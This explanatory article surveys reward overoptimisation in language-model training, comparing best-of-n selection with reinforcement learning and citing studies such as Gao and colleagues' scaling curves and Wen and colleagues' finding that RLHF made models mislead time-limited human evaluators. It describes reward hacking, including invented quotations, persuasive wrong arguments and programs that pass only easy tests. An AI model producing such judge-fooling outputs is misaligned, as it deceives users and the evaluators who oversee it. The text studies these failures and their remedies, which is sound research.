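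Some algorithms also give extra weight to a rare success. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer in a group of sixteen scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful answer has an advantage of 3.9. If half of them succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. Lambert points out that groups with few successes may come from the hardest problems, where the signal is most valuable. But a wrong answer that fools the judge gets the same large advantage if it is the group's only success. PPO's limit on changes can have the opposite effect, because a rare token that has just become much more likely may hit the limit and get no further increase from that batch.

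Intermediate steps can make a rare trick much easier to reach. Suppose one wrong answer in 100 has a very confident tone, one in 100 of those mentions a source, and one in ten of those includes an invented quotation. The complete trick then occurs in one wrong answer in 100,000. If the judge rewards only the complete trick, training can't reinforce it until it appears in a sample. But if the judge also rewards confidence on its own, training first makes confidence common, and mentions of sources become about 100 times as frequent. If the judge rewards those too, they become common in turn, and invented quotations soon appear in one wrong answer in ten. Each step reinforces something that already appears in roughly one wrong answer in 100 or more.

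Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems, with and without partial credit. When the score was the share of tests that a program passed, the model's rate of solving a problem on the first try rose from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent. When a program scored only if it passed every test, the rate fell to 9.2 per cent. These results fit the idea that partial credit helps training to reach outputs that are rare at first. However, the fall below the starting level suggests that the all-or-nothing score did more than slow learning, and the study measured correct programs rather than outputs that fool a judge.

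Training can also make rare outputs rarer. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the answers in a batch gain probability, others lose it. In the same experiment, the share of problems that the version with partial credit solved at least once in 128 tries fell from 54.1 to 51.6 per cent. Bagirov and colleagues infer that some correct programs that the original model occasionally wrote had become almost unattainable. An unusual error could become rarer in the same way if training never sampled it. Best-of-n with a very large n might then find errors in the reference model's outputs that the trained model no longer makes.

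### What training changes besides the probability

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can also change the model's answers to other questions. When best-of-n returns £48 for the coat, the model's answer to a question about a discounted bicycle stays the same, but training adjusts weights that the model uses for both questions. If training makes the mistaken method more likely for coats, it will probably do so for bicycles, and perhaps for questions about tax or population growth that also involve reversing a percentage. Lambert describes RLHF as generalising across domains far better than training on written examples does. Developers value this when the model learns a sound method, but nothing in the update prevents a mistaken method from generalising too.

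A learned habit also remains after the judge is replaced. If developers discover that their reward model overrates invented quotations, a product that uses best-of-n can switch to another reward model, and the old one will not affect the next answer. Reinforcement learning, however, builds the old reward model's influence into the trained model's weights. Removing it takes further training or a return to an earlier copy, and users who downloaded the model may keep the faulty version.

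Training may also affect the model's ability to check its own answers. Before training, the model might give the £48 answer one time in twenty but usually say it is wrong when asked. Best-of-n leaves this ability intact, so the reference model could still help catch its own mistakes. Training changes the weights that produce both the answer and the check. Afterwards, the model might still recognise the error it now makes routinely, or it might defend the mistaken method when asked. The judge's score for the original answer could be the same in either case, so only a separate test can show which has happened.

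### Why a perfectly accurate judge can teach slowly

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, as Razin and colleagues note. A policy-gradient update, however, also uses the distances between the scores.

A judge might score the clear £50 answer 7.00, the muddled £50 answer 6.99, the £48 answer 6.98, the £20 answer 6.97 and gibberish 0. It ranks these perfectly, so best-of-n returns a right answer whenever the model draws one. But the model never writes gibberish, and among the answers it does write, no advantage is larger than about 0.02, so the updates hardly change the weights. The flawed judge from the earlier example ranks £48 highest, but its scores differ by several points. Training with it would quickly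 eliminate the £20 answers and, for a while, raise the share of right answers faster than training with the first judge.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the model's own answers and their mean. They prove that, other things being equal, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 100 therefore raises the lower limit on training time by a factor of about 4.6. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without making the judge more informative, so in their experiments they first put all reward models on a common scale.

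For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models as judges. A separate, stronger reward model supplied the gold score. One judge ranked every pair exactly as the gold score did, but the researchers had deliberately compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. The others ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the model's own answers correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The gold score rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate judge than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect judges even raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself.

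This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges and could begin to fall. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models reached a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence. Their gold score came from another reward model, so the experiment compares speeds of learning and can't show how many false answers people would have accepted.

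A trick that the judge overrates by a wide margin has a large advantage whenever it appears, and if the model produces it often enough, it adds to the variance in reward that training depends on. The outputs that the judge overrates most can therefore be among those that training reinforces fastest.

Variance in reward also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's usual answers but nearly identical scores to another's, so the first may learn faster from the same judge than the second.

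### Training on the winners of selection

Rejection sampling, as Lambert uses the term, combines the two methods by training the model on the answers that selection picks. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and the training step is the same as for imitating written examples. The method discards low-scoring answers without training the model to make them less likely.

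If the model learned to reproduce the winners exactly, then after one round a single draw from it would have the same distribution as best-of-n applied to the original model. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n again to this new model is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original. After k rounds, the model behaves like best-of-n^k, and an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to n^k. Five rounds with n = 8 are equivalent to selecting once from 8^5, or 32,768, answers.

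The quotation trick, which starts at one in 100,000, would grow like this if the judge always preferred it:

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent n | Share of answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 512 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 28% |
| 6 | 262,144 | 93% |

Drawing 32,768 answers to one question would take too long for users of an ordinary product, but six rounds of drawing eight are practical. Sessa and colleagues propose repeated rounds for this reason, with n as low as 2. They warn that too large an equivalent n will eventually cause overoptimisation. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a smoother variant in which the reference model is a moving average of successive versions.

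The table assumes perfect imitation and enough data. With 1,000 training prompts, the first round yields 8,000 answers, and the chance that any of them contains the trick is only about 8 per cent. With 100,000 prompts, the trick would appear about eight times. Real imitation is also inexact, and a model may learn the general style of the winning answers and apply it more widely than it appears in those answers.

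El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried one round of this kind with a simulated audience as the judge. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write product sales pitches, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between the two versions, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the majority's choice. They then tested it on 1,024 new items for each task.

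GPT-4o flagged test outputs as containing false or harmful content, and people checked its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of test outputs it flagged.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
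| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 7.78 | 6.64 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The test items were new, so the changes had carried over from the training items. The changes had also persisted without the judge, since GPT-4o examined what the trained model wrote with no new round of selection.

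Falsehood and approval did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular with the simulated audience while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won almost exactly half of their contests with the original model's pitches, so the extra falsehoods brought practically no advantage. El and Zou also tested a variant in which the model learned to predict the audience's comments. Real people preferred the pitches of a Llama model trained that way in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), which suggests that some of what pleased the simulated audience pleased people too.

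Picking one of two drafts can at most double the rate of any kind of content. If Qwen had learned to imitate the winning drafts perfectly, its rate of social media disinformation would therefore have risen from 1.66 per cent to at most 3.32 per cent, but El and Zou measured 3.97 per cent. Training may have spread the habit beyond the posts that won. The excess could also be chance, because the measured rates amount to only about 17 and 41 posts on 1,024 articles. Checking the untrained model's winning drafts for disinformation, with many more articles, would help separate the effect of selection from any further effect of training.

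## Overoptimisation curves for selection and for reinforcement learning

Both methods keep raising the proxy score as optimisation continues. Tracking the gold score at the same time means regrading many answers at many stages, and people are too slow and expensive for that. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods, they therefore replaced human graders with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the gold score.

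### A reward model in place of people

This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest to serve as proxies. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO with no KL penalty, and recorded the gold model's scores throughout.

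Because the gold model can grade any number of answers, Gao and colleagues could extend the curves far beyond the amount of optimisation a product would use. They first ran best-of-n with up to 1,000 draws per prompt and chose a formula that fitted the results. They then ran it with up to 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to points they already had.

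### Two formulas and their peaks

Under both methods the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-n, the gold score is

R = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d × (a − b × ln d)

R is scaled so that the reference model averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient a describes the curve's initial rise, and b describes how strongly it bends down. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried gave worse fits or worse predictions.

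The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula equals b, so the peak's height is b × d.

Suppose, using invented values, that a is 0.4 for selection and 0.24 for reinforcement learning, and that b is 0.1 for both. The gold score for selection then peaks at 0.4, when d = 2, or 4 nats. The gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at about 0.41, when ln d = 1.4, or about 16 nats.

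| KL divergence (nats) | Draws that selection needs | Gold score, selection | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 64 | out of reach | – | 0.26 |
| 121 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

With these numbers, nobody could draw enough samples for selection to push the score much below its starting point. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, since it reaches 121 nats if training continues.

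The reinforcement learning peak's position is also much more sensitive to proxy quality than the selection peak's, because it depends on a/b through an exponent. If a better proxy lowered b from 0.1 to 0.08 for both methods, the selection peak would move from 4 to about 6 nats and its height would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. The reinforcement learning peak would move from 16 to 55 nats and its height would rise from 0.41 to 0.59.

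b fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, so the curves differed only in b. This makes it possible to estimate the peak for a larger proxy before training against it.

The amount of data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for it.

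Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger language model exploits a proxy's weaknesses sooner. They compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes are a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of much larger models.

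### Comparing the methods at equal proxy score

Gao and colleagues reject the conclusion that reinforcement learning is safer, although in the table it is at its best at 16 nats, where selection has lost everything it gained. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas that of training without a penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence therefore represents a different amount of optimisation under each method.

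The same difficulty affects comparisons that favour selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work in which best-of-n often achieved a higher win rate than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Selection therefore moves the model less for the same benefit, but some of the movement in reinforcement learning may be harmless. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it", which KL divergence treats as completely different outputs. A model that came to prefer contractions could therefore have a large KL divergence from the original model without any change in the meaning of its outputs.

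Gao and colleagues therefore plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods push up. The two curves then looked much more alike. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. On this evidence, reinforcement learning does not damage the gold score more than selection does for the same rise in proxy score.

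When Gao and colleagues added the widely used KL penalty, training levelled off earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence did not change. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they left it out of their main experiments. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### What bends the curves

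Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise, as when a proxy score is the sum of quality and an independent bell-curve error. The fraction of any rise in such a score that is real is

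variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error's variance is half that of quality, two-thirds of every gain in proxy score is a gain in quality. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues see this effect in the difference between its slope and a. If the proxy score rose by 0.6 for each unit of d while a was 0.4, a third of the apparent gain would have been noise.

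They attribute most of the downturn to a different cause, extremal Goodhart. Optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and its scores track quality less well on these answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so even when answers are so long that extra length no longer helps. On this interpretation, b measures how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers, so the fall in b with proxy size means that larger proxies are more robust.

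Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In a gold-score curve, causal Goodhart would look much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart would require a model that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-generation models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

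These are interpretations of the curves, and the experiments did not test them separately. A calculation by Wahi shows that a decline can also have causes other than unfamiliar answers. It uses a toy model with a short list of possible outputs and two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One proxy overrates poor outputs that the reference model rarely gives. With this proxy, the true reward of the KL-penalised optimum rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls to about 0.40. The other proxy overrates an output that the reference model already gives often, and the true reward falls from the start under both the KL-penalised optimum and best-of-n.

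An immediate decline therefore hints that the judge overrates something the reference model often writes, which would make the error a surfaced one. A late decline is harder to interpret. In the coat example, the £48 answer is fairly common, at one in twenty, yet the share of right answers still rises before it falls.

### Several judges instead of one

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that only one of them overrates should be easy to spot. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea under both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The researchers used openly available models, with 1.4 billion parameters for the language model, 7 billion for the gold reward model and up to 1.3 billion for the proxies. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, to match roughly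 how often human raters disagree.

Each ensemble contained five proxies, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Coste and colleagues combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean to penalise disagreement. The invented scores in the table show how the choice of method can matter for the coat question.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
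|---|---|---|---|---|
| "£48" | 9, 8, 8, 7, 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 4.8 |
| "£50" | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.7 |

The mean still favours £48, because one sceptical model can't outweigh four enthusiastic ones. The other two rules favour £50.

With best-of-n, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty removed the decline up to the limit of 12,500 draws. Using the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was higher than with a single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

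Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n, probably because PPO moves much further from the reference model and can reach answers that all five proxies overrate. Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergences that could exceed 150 nats for PPO, compared with about 8.4 for the largest best-of-n runs, although they calculated the two figures differently. The same two rules reduced the decline under PPO but did not remove it until they added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single proxy, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and the final gold score was much lower, as one would expect if the penalty mainly stops training early.

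An ensemble doesn't protect against a mistake that its members share. If raters tend to approve the £48 answer, all five proxies will learn to reward it, and their agreement will look like confidence. Mislabelling a quarter of the comparisons makes the data noisier, but it doesn't reproduce a weakness that most raters share, so these experiments don't test the more dangerous case.

### Reshaping the curve during training

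Another remedy is to replace the judge before the model has learned too much about its weaknesses. Developers can collect new human comparisons on the model's latest answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score becomes

R = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

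With the invented coefficients, training to d = 4 in one stage yields a gold score of 0.41. Four stages of length 1 yield 0.24 each, or 0.96 in total. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. It must fail for very short stages, where the formula breaks down. Fresh reward models would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

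*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) changes the training algorithm instead. The method lowers the estimated value of tokens that would take the answer outside the range of text the reward model was trained on, and leaves other values unchanged. In training runs with proxies of three sizes, the proxy and gold scores both kept rising. The paper attributes this to the model producing fewer answers outside that range, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' view of what causes the downturn.

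The same paper reports that a competing method held the proxy score close to a chosen threshold throughout training, yet the gold score kept changing. A steady proxy score therefore does not show that the model's answers have stopped getting worse.

Better accuracy on a test set does not guarantee that a reward model will be better to train against, either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a score. On held-out examples, these models consistently beat versions that give a score directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a language model was trained against them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the gold score also rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward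 model.

### Stopping selection at its peak

For best-of-n, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer answers. This doesn't change the shape of the curve, but the user stops at the top. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that turning point. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, but developers have to collect them only once and can use a slower, stronger judge. Because HedgeTune looks for a point where the slope is zero, it could settle on the wrong one if the curve turned more than once.

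Khalaf and colleagues also use HedgeTune to adjust soft best-of-n, which doesn't always return the top answer. It picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(λ × proxy score)

At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Suppose sixteen draws for the coat question contain one £48 answer with a score of 8, ten £50 answers with a score of 7 and five £20 answers with a score of 1. Ordinary selection returns £48. Soft selection with λ = 1 returns £48 21 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always returns £50, because the ten £50 answers together outweigh the one answer that scores slightly higher.

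To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy misleading only among its highest-scoring answers. Even when this affected only the top 5 per cent, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. With realistic proxies, trained on noisy labels, soft selection kept true reward near its peak as n grew. If the proxy was wrong from the start, tuning correctly led to no selection.

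Performance can start to fall at values of n that products might use. Jinnai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it fell beyond 16 draws when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In their own experiments, it fell beyond 32 draws when the proxy had little training data. To reduce the problem, they add to each answer's score its average similarity to the other candidates, so an unusual answer needs a higher proxy score to win. This method beat ordinary best-of-n in a wide range of settings. They also tried selecting with a penalty based on KL divergence, the usual choice in training, but it mostly brought no improvement.

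### Pessimism about unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also penalise unusual answers, but they measure unusualness with the reward model's internal signals. They trained a small network to predict those signals on the language model's ordinary answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty based on the prediction error from the answer's score.

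They tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 draws per question. The gold label was whether the final answer was correct, so these curves measure errors directly rather than through a second reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and, after the arrow, at 512 draws.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
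|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak and removed most of the decline. The researchers had trained the small network only on GSM8K questions, so the other two sets tested it on unfamiliar material. On those two sets, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. On BIG-Bench Hard, fewer than 2 per cent of the answers selected by the reward model's score were correct.

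Caution can only help with errors that look unusual. The £48 answer is a common mistake in an ordinary style, so a network trained on the model's typical answers would be unlikely to flag it. Caution should therefore work better against strange answers that turn up in a very large sample than against mistakes the model makes often.

### Optimising for wins instead of points

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question the use of average gold scores. Reward models learn from comparisons that show which answer is better but not by how much. They instead measure success by the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half. They measure the judge's error, ε, as the rate at which it misjudges pairs of the reference model's ordinary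 answers.

They prove that, by this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any selection method can offer. The choice of n matters because the part of their bound that reflects the judge's mistakes grows roughly as n × ε. They therefore propose a variant that draws n answers, keeps the top 1/M of them by proxy score and returns one of those at random. The error term is then M × ε, which does not grow with n.

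In the coat question, with M = 2 and many draws, the method picks from the top half of the judge's ranking. There, 5 of every 50 answers are the wrong £48 answer, so 90 per cent of the returned answers are right. With M = 16, the £48 answers make up most of the top sixteenth, and only 20 per cent of the returned answers are right. The curve flattens in both cases, but its height depends on M, which the developers still have to choose.

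### A test with a robot arm

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a verifier predicted each one's result and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as noise in the positions of objects, and used an accurate simulator for the gold score.

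In one group of tasks near a simulated human hand, the verifier overestimated how strongly the arm would respond to commands. As the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, the share of attempts that finished the task safely fell from 82 to 70 per cent, and safety violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed the effect clearly.

Soft selection helped modestly over all 60 tasks. With the same error in the verifier, it raised safe completion with 75 candidates from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent. With noise in the positions of objects, it raised safe completion only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error. Changing the weights of safety and progress in the score helped in the tasks near the hand but made results worse under another kind of error.

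### What a gold score leaves out

Most of these curves use a reward model as the gold standard, but that model also has weaknesses. Gao and colleagues give an example in which best-of-n used one of the smaller proxies to choose an answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The chosen answer was a sponge with ten draws, a tornado with 100 to 1,000 draws, and a pothole with 30,000.

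| Draws | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model rightly marked the tornado down, though that answer would have fooled few people. It then scored the pothole above the sponge, so selection ended with its highest gold score on this question even though the answer was wrong. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions follow the average trend only loosely, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

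They say explicitly that their set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want. Raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they asked for. Such an answer misleads them by exploiting a weakness in their preferences. In the experiment, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so an answer that exploits a weakness in them counts as an improvement.

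The average also doesn't show what kind of failure has occurred. Lambert describes some overoptimised models that give long, confident answers which are no more helpful, and others that repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model. Both kinds of failure can lower the gold score, but only the first is likely to convince anyone. Suppose a model gets 30 answers in 100 wrong and people accept 9 of those. After heavy optimisation it gets 40 wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 70 to 60 whatever the new errors look like. If the ten new errors are gibberish, people still accept 9 wrong answers, and the false positive rate falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent. If all ten are convincing, people accept 19, and the rate rises to 47.5 per cent.

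Curves based on an answer key are more relevant here, because they at least count wrong answers. Yu and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer that the reward model ranked near the top of 1,000. In the problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds. The answer used half of David's 100 pounds instead, and explained every step at length. A hurried reader could easily accept it. But its final number was also not in the required format, and Yu and colleagues did not have people judge it, so we can't tell from the accuracy curve how many of the extra errors at 512 draws were persuasive in this way.

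A gold score can improve even while the judge misses more errors. When object positions were noisy, increasing the number of candidate movements from one to 75 raised the robot's rate of safe completion over all 60 tasks from 43.8 to 44.5 per cent and lowered its rate of violations from 10.3 to 9.8 per cent. On 40 of those tasks, Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that never chose a movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe. They applied it to the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidates. The rule chose a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates.

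## How RLHF was reported to mislead human evaluators, and the dispute over the result

Most overoptimisation experiments use a reward model or an answer key in place of people. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) instead paid people to judge whether each output was right. They gave a model the same questions before and after RLHF. After training, the model was about as accurate as before, but the evaluators accepted many more of its wrong outputs. Later that year, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the effect.

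### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it, but only the choice counted towards correctness. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

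The reference models were Llama-2-7B, which had learned the reading task from 531 written examples, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which had learned the programming task from 2,148 sample solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with PPO, using two rewards for reading and one for programming.

One of the reading rewards came from a task-specific reward model, trained on verdicts that people had made without a time limit on answers and arguments like those in the experiment. The other came from a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better reply.

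For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues therefore watched evaluators in a pilot study and found that they often relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers designed the training reward to imitate this habit. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones passed by the most programs from the reference model.

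This rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, while true correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The rule therefore imitated a human judge well, including the judge's main weakness. A program that handled two simple inputs and failed on everything else still earned the full reward.

### The evaluators and their time limits

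Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers through Upwork for the reading task and 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, for the programming task. Each evaluated ten practice outputs. The researchers then dropped those who made too many mistakes, agreed blindly with the model, cheated or were careless, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers.

The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but at 250 words a minute they could read only about a fifth of it. They therefore had to rely on the argument and on finding the relevant sentences quickly. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

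For each output, evaluators chose one of five confidence levels, from certainly wrong to certainly right. Wen and colleagues counted confidence above 50 per cent as acceptance, so they treated an unsure evaluator as rejecting the output. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

The readers saw an argument for the model's choice but none against it, which probably made errors harder to catch. In another human study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people were least likely to trust wrong answers when they saw both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. Language models acting as judges can have the same difficulty. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they tended to accept plausible stories when only one side made its case.

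### More approval without more accuracy

Wen and colleagues compared the models on 250 questions per dataset. The table shows the change in the share of outputs that evaluators accepted, the share of verdicts that were wrong in either direction, and the false positive rate.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Mistaken verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
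| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF, even though they could read the passage.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that both models got wrong, so the rates can't have risen just because the trained model was left with harder questions. The reading task had only two possible answers, so when both models were wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer. The evaluators' greater willingness to accept that answer after RLHF must have come from the argument given for it. The comparison is less strict in the programming task, because two wrong programs could differ in how wrong they were as well as in how convincing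 they looked.

The other two columns give an estimate of how many more wrong answers users would end up believing. Approval counts every output that evaluators accepted, right or wrong. Mistaken verdicts are wrong outputs that they accepted and right outputs that they rejected. Adding the two gives

approval + mistaken verdicts = 2 × (wrong and accepted) + all right outputs

If the share of right outputs stays the same, half of the combined increase is therefore an increase in accepted wrong outputs, about 11 points in the first row, 8 in the second and 14 in the third. In the programming task, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' acceptance of right answers also fell by about 5 points. If correctness did rise, each point of that rise would lower the estimates for wrong outputs by half a point.

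The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Of the 250 questions, Wen and colleagues drew 200 in roughly equal numbers from those both models got right and those both got wrong, and 50 from those only one model got right. They then reweighted the results to represent the whole dataset. The false positive rates are therefore based on about 100 questions per run. If each output received one verdict, the increases of 18 to 24 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

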